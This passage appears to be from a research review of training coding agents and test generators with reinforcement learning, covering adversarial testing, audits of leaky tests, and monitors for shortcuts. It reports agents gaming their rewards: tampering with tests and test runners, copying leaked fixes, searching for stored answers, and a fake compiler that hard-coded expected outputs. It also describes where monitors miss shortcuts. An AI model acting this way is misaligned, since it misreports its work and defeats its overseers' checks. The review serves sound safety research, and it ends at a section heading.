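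Searching harder for difficult programs made the tester's outputs less accurate. The researchers varied how many programs the 7B version could sample before giving up:

| Maximum attempts | Share of adversarial programs | Revealing inputs | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.1% | 47.96% | 74.09% |
| 20 | 23.0% | 49.50% | 72.99% |
| 30 | 23.7% | 49.94% | 70.69% |

Going from 10 to 30 attempts raised the share of revealing inputs by 2.0 points and lowered the share of correct outputs by 3.4 points. At 30 attempts, outputs were slightly less accurate than without the adversarial loop. The comparison doesn't include the share of successful tests, so it doesn't show whether the extra attempts helped or harmed the final goal.

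Artificial bugs worked less well than natural ones. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to write a program with a subtle flaw that would pass the test, the 7B tester's success rate was 30.7% with constant replacement and 32.7% with targeted replacement, both below the 34.0% it reached without an opponent. But with targeted replacement it predicted 76.3% of outputs correctly, more than any other version. Li and colleagues suggest that the artificial bugs made the reward for exposing faults harder to earn, so the model optimized mainly for the separate reward for correct outputs.

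### Training the opponent

Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, also trained the model that writes the programs. Their method, UTRL, alternates between improving the tester and improving the coder. The tester writes a set of tests T, and its reward combines two parts:

$$r = \lambda R_{\text{disc}} + (1-\lambda)R_{\text{valid}}, \qquad R_{\text{valid}} = \frac{\text{number of valid tests}}{\max(|T|,\tau)}$$

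The discrimination reward, R_disc, is the share of the coder's programs that fail at least one valid test. In the paper's example, three of five tests are valid and four of six programs fail at least one of those three, so R_disc is 0.667. Invalid tests do not count towards R_disc. The validity reward is added separately, and the weight λ balances the two.

Without a minimum number of tests, τ, a tester would earn the full validity reward for writing a single trivial test. If τ is 10, that test earns only 0.1. Ten trivial tests would still earn the full amount, so the discrimination reward must give the tester enough incentive to write nontrivial ones.

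In the first round, the discrimination reward levelled off at 0.626. The researchers then trained the coder to pass the tester's valid tests, and the same tester's reward dropped to 0.375. Further training raised it to 0.447, and a third round brought no notable improvement. The reward dropped because the coder had improved, not because the tester had got worse. Correct programs, which no valid test can catch, don't explain most of the drop, since the coder solved only 15.3% of the evaluation problems on its first attempt after UTRL training.

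Because the opponent adapts, the training reward is a poor measure of progress, and comparing testers requires a fixed task. Lee and colleagues used each tester to choose among 32 programs written by another model. The chosen program was correct 9.8% of the time with the untrained tester, 14.9% after UTRL training, 13.3% with tests from GPT-4.1 and 20.3% with reference tests. The second-round tester also chose better than the first-round tester, even though its discrimination reward was lower.

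The coder also improved, reaching 15.3%, compared with 15.9% for a coder trained on reference tests and less than 12% for one trained on GPT-4o's tests. UTRL needs no reference tests, but it still depends on reference programs, as the review *LLM-Based Test Generation* points out.

### Balancing validity and difficulty

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, trained a coder and a tester together and let the tester read the program it was testing. They used two separate models because a single model in both roles could collude with itself, writing trivial tests that its own programs would pass. The tester writes five tests at a time, and its reward is

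$$r = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)D$$

where V is the share of valid tests and D measures difficulty. At first, D is the share of tests that the coder's program fails. Later, the researchers keep a "Mistake Book" of tests that the coder has failed before, and D becomes

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}} + 1)$$

where P_old and P_new are the program's pass rates on the stored tests and the new ones. The tester earns more if its new tests are harder than the stored ones.

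The researchers replace any wrong expected output with the correct one before measuring difficulty. Difficulty credit is added to validity credit and doesn't depend on it, so a hard input can earn difficulty credit even if the tester predicted the wrong output. Suppose α, the weight on validity, is 0.5 and there are no stored tests. Five valid tests that the program passes earn 0.5. Five tests with wrong expected outputs also earn 0.5 if the program fails on every input. Five valid tests, two of which the program fails, earn 0.7. The first set would earn the maximum reward if α were 1, as would the second if α were 0.

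Training with 1.5-billion-parameter models confirmed this. Wang and colleagues scored the tester by multiplying the accuracy of its tests by their mutation score. The product was 7.1 at α = 0.5 and 3.9 at α = 0, barely above the untrained model's 3.6. At α = 1, the tester learned to write trivial tests, which inflated the coder's rewards without challenging it. When the researchers removed the need to predict outputs, the product fell to 2.4.

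Reading the program helped the tester find specific bugs. In one task, the coder had to list every distinct set of three numbers with a given sum. Its program passed all eight human-written tests but could list the same set twice. After training, the tester wrote inputs such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which exposed the mistake. Hiding the program from the tester lowered the product from 7.1 to 5.6 and the coder's average score from 57.0% to 55.0%. Removing the Mistake Book lowered the coder's score to 55.8% but hardly affected the tester.

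A separate opponent helped less overall. Wang and colleagues also trained a single model in both roles and prevented collusion by hiding the programs from it when it wrote tests.

| Model size | Test accuracy: one model | Test accuracy: *Code-A1* | Mutation score: one model | Mutation score: *Code-A1* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 23.4% | 27.1% | 28.9% | 26.4% |
| 3B | 29.6% | 30.9% | 50.9% | 49.6% |
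| 7B | 35.1% | 37.2% | 55.6% | 53.1% |

At every size, *Code-A1*'s tests were more often correct but killed slightly fewer mutants. Its lead of 0.2 to 0.4 points on the combined measure therefore came entirely from accuracy, even though half of the reward was for difficulty. One possible reason is that the tester learned to target the coder's typical mistakes, which may differ from the small changes that mutation tools make.

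## Audits that run tests against correct and incorrect code

A test generator's reward can rise because the generator finds more faults or because it has learned a shortcut, and the training curve may look the same either way. To find out which, a designer can run the generated tests on the reference solution and on solutions known to be wrong, and check whether they accept the first and reject the rest. The same method works on the tests that come with a dataset, which determine a coding agent's reward when it trains on that dataset.

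### Checks for a test generator

Suppose a designer has a reference solution for each task, a few other correct solutions and a pool of wrong ones. Two numbers summarise how a test does on them. The acceptance rate is the share of correct programs that pass, and the rejection rate is the share of wrong programs that fail. Together, the results often point to a particular problem:

| Reference | Other correct programs | Wrong programs | Likely explanation |
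|---|---|---|---|
| passes | pass | most fail | good test |
| passes | pass | pass | permissive test |
| passes | many fail | most fail | the test checks a detail that the task doesn't require |
| fails | fail | fail | broken test or wrong expected output |
| fails | fail | some pass | the test endorses a bug |

A designer who runs only the reference and the wrong programs can't tell the first row from the third. For example, the sorting test that requires equal items to stay in their original order would look excellent until another correct program failed it.

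Another warning sign during training is a growing share of tests that give the same result on every program, as long as the pool contains both correct and incorrect programs.

Designers should also log each part of the reward separately, because the total can rise while the generator catches fewer wrong programs. Suppose half of the reward is for valid tests and half is for catching wrong programs. If validity rises from 60% to 100% while the catch rate falls from 30% to 20%, the total rises from 0.45 to 0.60.

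Comparing generated tests with tests that developers wrote can reveal what the generator leaves out. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) made this comparison for its own test writer, which was trained by reinforcement learning. In one task, the generated test checked only one of the two places that needed testing.

### Judging many fixes for the same bug

For bugs in real projects, the usual check is that a generated test fails on the original code and passes on the reference fix, which is also the first condition in *EXECCRITIC*'s reward. *SWT-Bench* (2024) used this check and found such tests useful for choosing fixes. When one coding agent kept only the fixes that passed its own tests, its precision more than doubled.

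A test can meet this condition and still misjudge other fixes. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, collected 82,579 patches, or proposed code changes, that coding agents had written for 619 tasks. About a third were correct according to the official tests. The researchers then ran suites of tests generated by 12 model and agent combinations on every patch. These are the results for four of them:

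| Model | Passes the usual check | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | No errors on a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The last column shows the share of tasks on which a suite passed the usual check, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one. The best combination reached only 9.21%. Its tests were good at rejecting wrong patches, but they also rejected half of the correct ones. Its lead over the two Claude models in the table is not statistically significant.

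The joint measure is very strict. With an average of 133 patches per task, a suite that judged each patch correctly 98% of the time would judge every patch correctly on only about 7% of tasks, assuming independent errors. The separate acceptance and rejection rates are therefore better for tracking a generator during training.

Some of the errors may also come from the official labels. In one task, a web server failed to start when its configuration listed several network addresses. The generated test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, and required an error for an empty list, which they don't require. The bug report given to the agent mentions neither behaviour. Lu and colleagues had screened out tasks with poor official tests, but the official labels still counted both choices against the generated test.

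These measurements can also improve training. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of test writing. Its tests classified every patch correctly on 2.26% of tasks when the examples were selected by the usual check, and on 3.23% when the same amount of data was selected by acceptance and rejection, a difference of six tasks. The average rates are firmer evidence of improvement. Acceptance rose from 44.0% to 50.3%, and rejection rose from 59.0% to 64.4%.

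### How many tasks accept a wrong fix

An audit can also start from the tests and search for wrong code that passes them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) mainly studies SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from real Python projects. For 49 of these tasks, Rajan asked a language model to write patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. The model saw the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and was told not to reproduce that fix.

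A patch that passes the tests may still be wrong, so Rajan compared each passing patch with the reference fix. If the changed lines differed, another model wrote a script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan counted a task as hackable if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference on any of these inputs.

| Attacking model | Hackable tasks | Tasks where the difference appears on a case stated in the issue |
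|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference fix, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Without the comparison, the first figure would have been 28.6%, because on three tasks the only passing patches were equivalent to the reference fix. The comparison matters even more when the attacker can't see the reference, because 31% of the passing patches in those runs were the reference fix, which is often the shortest way to pass the tests.

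The tests were the same in every row, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. It also depends on the number of attempts. Each run of the stronger attacker found 28 or 29 hackable tasks, but the three runs together found 35. An agent in training differs from all of these attackers because it doesn't see the reference fix but may attempt the same task many times.

A patch that differs from the reference may be a valid alternative rather than a hack. Counting only the passing patches that a human reader judged to be hacks lowers the weaker attacker's rate from 22.4% to 16.3%. Nobody checked the stronger attacker's patches this way. The 49 tasks also come from only two projects, so the rates may not hold for the whole benchmark.

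Rajan then tested whether models do better on hackable tasks. Across 134 public submissions, models' solve rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that the stronger attacker had hacked than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arises because tasks that an attacker can pass dishonestly tend to be ones that models can pass at all. After accounting for that and pooling the three runs, Rajan still found a modest effect (p = 0.014). High scores on a group of tasks are therefore weak evidence that their tests are faulty.

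### Wrong fixes in training data

Rajan also looked for wrong fixes in data already used to train a model. The developers of the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B fine-tuned it on 5,016 recorded attempts at fixing bugs, all of which had passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of the patches, one per task, with the reference fixes. All of them differed from the reference in text, 60.7% behaved differently on at least one input, and 19.4% (169 patches) behaved differently on a case that the issue describes.

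A model reviewed those 169 and labeled 60 as wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873), 91 as harmless, for example because they only changed the order or format of the output, and 18 as unclear. One wrong fix loaded only 400 of 589 components, and another handled only the exact path in the test. A second model, which wasn't given the first model's labels, also labeled 56 of the 60 as wrong and added 32 more. The rate is 6.4% if both models have to agree and 10.5% if one is enough.

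No person labelled any of these training cases, and models from one family wrote the scripts and did all the reviewing, so the models may share blind spots. The execution results are more reliable, but they show only that two patches behave differently, not which one is wrong. The same procedure gave a rate of 5.4% in data from R2E-Gym, another training collection, and 2.3% in a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces.

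### Most of the repair tests were invalid

When an audit finds a wrong fix that passes the existing tests, a new test written to reject it can also reject correct code. Rajan had a model write such tests for the hackable tasks and ran them on the reference fix for each task. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference fix, so adding them to a reward would have penalised correct code. One asserted that a function decodes HTML symbols when its purpose is to encode them.

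Asking another model whether a test works is a poor substitute for running it. Rajan used a model to judge tests, and 61 of the tests it approved could be checked by running them. Only 31 passed on the reference and failed on the wrong patch. Fourteen failed on the reference, and 16 missed the wrong patch because they passed on both. In the run without an execution check, the judge rated seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

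The auditing software can have bugs too. One of Rajan's scripts applied the parts of a patch that fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway, so the results were for a patch that nobody had written. Rajan recommends treating a partly applied patch as an error, and a failed or skipped check as a failure.

Repair can work well with such checks. After a wider search, Rajan counted 324 wrong fixes in SWE-agent-LM's training data and obtained a working test for 290 of them, each confirmed by running it on both the reference and the wrong fix. But extensive repair doesn't guarantee a sound benchmark. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and a single round of attacks still found wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

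### Visible and held-out tests

An audit can also compare tests that an agent uses while working with tests that it never sees. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the held-out tests combine them. For example, a database might have separate visible tests for joining tables and grouping rows, and a held-out test that requires both. The researchers measure the gap

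$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

where each s is the share of tests passed. A reference implementation passes both sets, so a perfect score is possible.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. In the most extreme case, an agent asked to build a C compiler produced a program that stored the expected outputs of the visible tests. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier version in the same run was a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones, but the search procedure selected the fake one because its visible score was higher.

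Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed when combined. The held-out tests are also harder by design, so part of the gap measures ability.

Adding visible tests that combine features had mixed results. It reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but the gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task, which the researchers attribute to conflicting demands on tightly connected code. On several other tasks, the gap hardly changed. More tests helped when the agent could do the work but had no reason to, and could widen the gap when the work was too hard for the agent.

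A designer can measure a similar gap for a test generator by holding out some incorrect programs when computing the reward. If the generator catches 85% of the incorrect programs used in training but only 50% of the held-out ones, it has probably overfit to the training programs. The two groups need to be similarly difficult to catch, or the gap will partly reflect a difference in difficulty, as it does in *SpecBench*.

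### Agents as auditors of official tests

Many datasets treat any program that passes a programming contest's hidden tests as correct. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie et al., 2026) tested this assumption on 106 problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. Coding agents wrote new tests after seeing only the problem statement and one accepted solution, and the researchers ran these tests on 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted.

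The audit counted a program as wrong only if it failed a test whose input and expected output had both been checked. A separate checker confirmed that the problem statement allowed the input. Eight accepted solutions had to agree on the expected output, and simple but slow brute-force programs settled disputes. By this standard, one agent's tests exposed 589 faulty programs, or 2.9% of those accepted, and five agents together exposed 906. Human reviewers checked a sample of 203 findings and overturned none.

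The official tests were still slightly better at catching programs that AtCoder had rejected. They caught 93.6%, compared with 91.9–93.2% for the agents' tests and about 83% for the same number of random inputs. The agents' tests are therefore more useful as a supplement to the official tests than as a replacement.

None of these audits covers the rest of the grading system, such as how it keeps an agent's work separate from the code that computes the score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, used an automated auditor, BenchJack, to look for flaws in these parts as well as weak scoring rules. It found 219 flaws, in eight classes, across ten agent benchmarks.

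### When the reference is wrong or too narrow

Every audit of this kind depends on the answers it treats as correct. In the AtCoder audit, the first agent's tests initially flagged 729 programs. The researchers withdrew 125 of these flags because most of a larger sample of accepted programs agreed with the flagged program's output rather than that of the eight reference solutions. Almost all of the withdrawn flags (123) came from a single problem, so one bad reference answer had produced about a sixth of the initial flags. Across the five agents, they also dropped 1,094 programs that had failed only on inputs the problem didn't allow.

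A reference can also be correct but too narrow. In 15 of the cases that Rajan's reviewer considered harmless, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did. A test generator rewarded for matching the reference exactly would learn to write tests that reject such patches.

Human-written tests also often reject correct code. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. Two language models looked for checks that might reject a correct fix, then wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue. A suspected error counted only if the tests rejected this alternative, which happened in 55% of 2,001 tasks. A model judged whether the alternative was reasonable, but two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect requirements imposed by the tests and agreed that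 33 followed from neither the issue nor the existing code.

In one task, the issue asked for a warning without specifying its wording, but the hidden test required the developers' exact sentence. All eight patches in one group of attempts added a warning. Two used the right words and passed, while four failed only because of the wording. Group-normalised training therefore rewarded the model for guessing the developers' wording.

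Tests that reject correct fixes can make a task look hard. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A designer who assumes that tasks with a zero success rate are hard, and saves them for later in a curriculum, may be saving tasks with faulty tests.

Stricter tests can also reject correct solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a programming problem where generated tests cut the false-positive rate from 20.28% to 3.00% but lowered the share of correct solutions that passed from 100% to 80.52%. On another problem, very large inputs made most correct solutions time out. The paper limits how many correct solutions may fail and removes the worst generated tests first.

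Expert reviewers can judge code without a reference fix. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, four project maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected many that passed the tests. Maintainers can also reject working code because of its style, so their decisions don't measure correctness alone.

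### Do leaky tests harm training?

It is natural to assume that training on leaky tests, which let some wrong programs pass, produces a worse model, but the experiments disagree.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python problems, having fixed the main analysis before collecting the data. Five runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and five used a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. After 400 steps, the model trained on the larger set was only 0.20 points better on held-out problems. The 95% upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance. Two other small models gave similar results.

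The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and training didn't increase their share of the rewarded programs, even in follow-up runs of 800 steps. One reason is that the update doesn't favour a wrong program over a correct one when both pass. The larger, stricter test set also had faults. Of 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, only 47.57% were actually wrong.

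Zhang also found a way to identify, before training and with little compute, which problems had tests that would let wrong programs earn a reward. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and the audit took the ones that passed the original tests and measured what share of them failed the larger set. This share closely tracked how often wrong programs earned a reward on that problem during training (rank correlation 0.80).

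In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on bug fixing in real projects. They took 4,889 tasks on which a plausible wrong patch earned full reward, and trained one model with the original tests and another with strengthened ones. The model trained with the strengthened tests solved 59.1% of held-out tasks at step 200, while the other never exceeded 55.5% through step 350. The comparison appears to rest on one run of each kind, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

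In the SWE-Gym study, Zhang and colleagues compared three training runs that used stronger tests with three that did not. The stronger tests changed held-out scores by −0.1 points on one benchmark and +1.1 on another, both within the variation between runs. But the stronger tests covered only 143 of 512 tasks and caught only about a quarter of the wrong patches that otherwise passed.

The amount of leakage may explain some of the disagreement. All of the tasks in the *Arctic-SWE* comparison had leaky tests, compared with about 31% of the training problems in Zhang's experiment. The SWE-Gym study strengthened the tests for 28% of its tasks. The studies also used different models, task lengths and amounts of training. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) reports more sustained gains on medium and hard problems when the tests were better, but its comparison also changed the software that ran the programs.

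Another factor is how consistently the tests reward the same mistake. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) deliberately made the checker accept certain wrong answers. One pattern caused training to collapse when the checker always accepted it, and delayed training when the checker accepted it 80% of the time. At 50%, the model stopped exploiting the error and learned almost normally. A leaky test is like the first case because it passes the same wrong program every time, so the harm it does may depend on whether the model can easily produce that kind of program on many tasks.

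The evidence of harm is more consistent for tests that reject correct work. Zhang and colleagues trained models on 512 original SWE-Gym tasks and on 512 audited ones of similar difficulty, with three runs each. Training on the audited tasks led to held-out scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved gave no such gain, because those tasks rarely produced an update. The flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved did produce updates, and accounted for about a fifth of the groups it learned from. Before using generated tests as a reward, a designer should therefore check how many correct programs the tests reject as carefully as how many wrong ones they catch.

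## Records of training runs and the reviewers who read them

Running an agent's code can't expose every shortcut. If a coding agent finds a copy of the accepted fix and submits it, the code passes even the strictest tests because it is correct, but training has rewarded the agent for searching instead of programming. To notice this, someone has to read the trajectory, which records the commands the agent ran, the files it opened and the changes it made during one attempt.

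The most detailed published training records come from coding agents whose final reward depends on passing tests. Comparable records for test generators are scarce. The closest are brief remarks in experimental papers, such as Steenhoek and colleagues' observation that some of their models learned to write empty tests. The evidence from training records therefore applies to test generators only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close when a solution leaks, because a test generator that can run the reference solution can copy every expected output from it.

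### Which shortcuts went with success

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) used an automated review to look for suspect behaviour in its model Qwen-Turbo while the model worked on bug-fixing tasks from its training data. The team had already removed later versions of the code from each project's history and disabled network access for tasks that didn't need it. 59.99% of attempts passed the tests.

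| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Tampering with tests | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Tampering with the software that runs the tests | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Tailoring the fix to the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Looking up a fix from outside | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |

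Most of these behaviours were common but were associated with a below-average pass rate. Only the two ways of obtaining someone else's fix were associated with an above-average pass rate, and for outside lookups the difference was small.

These figures don't show that tampering makes an attempt less likely to pass. Agents may tamper mainly when they are stuck on a hard task, which they would probably have failed anyway. Likewise, existing solutions may be easier to find for some kinds of task. Comparing attempts at the same task with and without the behaviour would help separate these explanations. Retrieval was also only weakly correlated with success (0.054). It occurred in 4.3% of all attempts and, by these figures, in about 5.2% of those that passed.

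### Copied solutions among the rewarded attempts

In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a training run where the link was much stronger. They trained language models on several kinds of task at once. In one set of tasks, called CodeWorld, the agent adds a feature to a software project by changing several files. It earns a reward only if all the required tests pass, both for the new feature and for what already worked.

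In one early run, agents exploited finished code that remained in the environment, for example in build files or in a second copy of the project. This happened in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts but in 42.84% of those that earned a reward. An attempt that used this leftover code was about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't. The ratio for retrieved solutions in the Qwen Team's data was only about 1.2.

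Task difficulty probably explains much of the difference. Qwen-Turbo passed 60% of the time, so honest work often earned a reward. In CodeWorld, a model used to screen the tasks failed all eight attempts on 83% of them. When honest success is rare, even an uncommon shortcut can account for a large share of the rewards.

Zhang and colleagues calculate an attempt's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other attempts in its group of eight. Suppose seven attempts fail without copying and one copies the solution and passes. The copying attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −0.14, so training makes every step of the copying attempt more likely, including the search for the finished code. When the agent can't yet solve a task without copying, only attempts that copy get a positive advantage.

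Task selection can add to this problem. *Maco-RL*'s sampling method gives most of its budget to tasks that the agent has solved at least once, and favours those with low but non-zero success rates. A task solved in two of the last eight attempts gets about 90 times the weight of one solved in all eight. This is a sensible way to avoid groups in which every attempt fails, but a task gets the same weight whether its passes come from an emerging skill or from copying. If copying turns an unsolved task into one that passes a quarter of the time, the agent will practise that task more often. The researchers don't link the sampling method to the copying they observed, so this risk is an inference.

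Once copying succeeds in all eight attempts at a task, that task stops producing updates. But by then the agent may have learned to look for finished code on other tasks.

Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks they identified and protected the test files from changes. Removing a leak is better than penalising its use, because the agent can no longer exploit it. But this only works for leaks the designer knows about.

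### Penalising suspicious trajectories

The Qwen Team also tried to discourage shortcuts during training. Its monitor checks the whole trajectory, including commands, network access, opened files and the final change, against a list of suspicious patterns. An attempt that matches one receives a lower reward. A reviewing agent regularly reads a sample of new trajectories, mainly ones that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and the team adds recurring shortcuts to the list.

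The team used three versions of SWE-bench to compare a model trained with this monitor and one trained without it. The table shows the averages, with the total pass rate calculated from the other figures.

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that matched a suspicious pattern | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed the tests and matched a pattern | 28.57% | 0.56% |
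| Passed the tests without matching a pattern | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate was 7.7 points lower with the monitor, so anyone who looked only at test results would have preferred the model that took more shortcuts. Without the monitor, the pass rate stayed high late in training while the share of clean passes fell sharply.

The fall from 28.57% to 0.56% needs careful interpretation because the same monitor supplied the penalty and measured the result. It would count an agent as clean if the agent learned a shortcut missing from its list. The 28.57% may also include attempts that would have passed anyway, such as when the agent opened a suspicious page but wrote its own fix. The rise in clean passes is more convincing, since an agent can't pass the tests just by avoiding the listed patterns. A second reviewer not used in training could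 have checked how many of those passes involved no shortcuts.

### How well models recognise shortcuts

In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested how accurately language models detect shortcuts in 517 trajectories, 268 with at least one shortcut and 249 without. A coding agent wrote the trajectories as realistic conversations between a user and an assistant, averaging 26 messages each. Three software engineers reviewed a larger set and accepted about 81% of it; the benchmark excludes the rest.

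The shortcuts fall into 54 kinds within ten broader categories. They include changing tests, writing code that works only for particular test cases, using leaked information, making code look better than it is, and interfering with the environment in which the code runs. About 39% of the trajectories contain more than one kind of shortcut.

The main score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising shortcuts and for recognising honest work. On the whole benchmark, a reviewer that called everything honest would score about 33%, and one that tossed a coin would score about 50%. GPT-5.2, the best of the six models, scored only 45% when it saw one trajectory at a time. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed most of the shortcuts.

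The models did better when they saw several trajectories side by side. GPT-5.2's score rose to 63%, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 34 points with groups of ten. The researchers also measured how well the models named the kind of shortcut they had found. That score improved mostly between one trajectory and five, and only a little more between five and ten.

Group-normalised training already produces several attempts at each task, so a designer could show them to a reviewer together. However, the models named shortcuts more accurately when 90% of a group was honest than when 25% was. Comparison may therefore help least when most attempts at a task use the same shortcut. The benchmark's scenarios were written separately, so the gain from comparison could be larger or smaller for repeated attempts at one task.

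The models were best at naming shortcuts that involved tests, scoring between 0.6 and 0.95. They scored between 0 and 0.4 on leaked information, misuse of tools and superficial style changes. This is a concern because copying leaked solutions was the shortcut most closely associated with reward in both sets of training records. A monitor with a list of suspicious patterns may do better on such cases, since opening a particular file leaves a clear trace.

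Deshpande and colleagues also read samples of the models' reasoning. Reviewers often accepted a shortcut because the user in the conversation had accepted it, or because the assistant had admitted its code's weaknesses. They also tended to dismiss poor solutions as weak engineering. Successful reviewers quoted specific code, worked out its consequences and compared it with what an honest solution would do.

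Taking a vote among several models might not help much. The three best models agreed on 90.9% of cases, about as often as repeated runs of a single model did, which suggests that they make many of the same mistakes.

### Suspicion scores for long tasks

A reviewer can also give a graded score instead of a yes or no. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on 1,300 attempts at 20 very long programming tasks, such as building a C compiler or rewriting a large program in another language. These were evaluation runs, so they show what finished models do, not how training changed them.

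A language model read each trajectory and the test results, then gave a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A score near 0 means honest work. A score of about 0.3 means the agent took at least one step towards a shortcut, such as probing the checking software. A score of 0.85 or more means the submitted work contains a deliberate way around the checks.

By this measure, the agent took a step towards a shortcut in 13.8% of attempts and submitted one in 10.2%. None of the 132 submitted shortcuts earned a reward. Each task had several layers of checks, and before accepting a task the researchers had used another agent to look for ways to cheat. If these had been training runs, the terminal reward would not have reinforced any of the shortcuts that the reviewer found.

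Desai and colleagues point out that the reviewer detects only shortcuts that leave traces in the trajectory or trigger one of the checks, so the rates are lower bounds. The finding that no shortcut succeeded has the same limitation, because a shortcut that got past both the checks and the reviewer would look like a legitimate success.

Among models with 200 attempts each, GPT-5.5 submitted shortcuts in 26.0% of attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The software around the model may also affect the rate. In a separate analysis of failed attempts, shortcuts accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures with one agent program and 24% with another, though the first figure is based on only 42 failures.

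### Searching for the answer when stuck

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models look for existing solutions even when there are none to find. Eight models, plus Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, each had three attempts to plan a fix for each of 20 problems in three large projects (Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM). The agents could read files but not change them and could not use the network, and the project history contained no later versions.

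Nearly every model tried to find the answer anyway. Gui describes three increasingly severe levels: looking for later versions in the project's ordinary history, searching the version-control system's internal storage, and searching the rest of the machine. Agents typically began with an honest attempt and started searching when it stalled. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be stored somewhere. After every search failed, it came up with its own plan.

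The two problems on which agents ran no searches were among the simplest, and one required only correcting an email address in a file header. If agents search mainly when they are stuck, that could also explain why most suspect behaviours in the Qwen Team's records were associated with lower pass rates.

Gui argues that the models learned this behaviour from training environments that leaked answers. *Maco-RL* shows how that could happen, but evaluation runs can't establish where the behaviour came from. The models might also have learned it from examples of programmers looking for existing fixes, or they might try anything available when stuck. A better test would compare two copies of a model, one trained with leaks and one without.

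The definition of cheating also affects the results. Gui counts some inspections of installed software in the most severe group, although they can be part of normal debugging. Every model inspected installed packages on one problem, but Gui accepts that this was probably ordinary engineering because the problem concerned the build system. It was the only suspect behaviour recorded for Claude. Gui also reports only whether a behaviour appeared in any of a model's three attempts at a problem, not how often it occurred.

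### Tests that agents write for themselves

The records also contain some evidence about test writing, because coding agents often test their own work before submitting it. Desai and colleagues found signs of inadequate checking in 524 of the 526 failed attempts they analysed.

Zhang and colleagues describe an attempt from early in training in which the agent had to write code that split a calculation across several processes and returned the combined result. Its code returned only each process's own part. The agent's tests contained the same mistake, so they all passed, but the code passed only 5 of the 13 official tests. In another early attempt, an agent had to add support for reading and writing a type of data table. It implemented and tested only reading, and all five official tests for writing failed.

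Later in training, attempts at both tasks included more thorough tests, and the code passed every official test. This fits Mohsin and colleagues' finding that learning to repair code can also make an agent's tests less permissive. However, Zhang and colleagues chose these pairs to illustrate improvement. The examples show how an agent's misunderstanding of a task can carry over into its tests, but because the final reward was for the code, they don't show what happens when training rewards the tests.

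### When a detector becomes a reward

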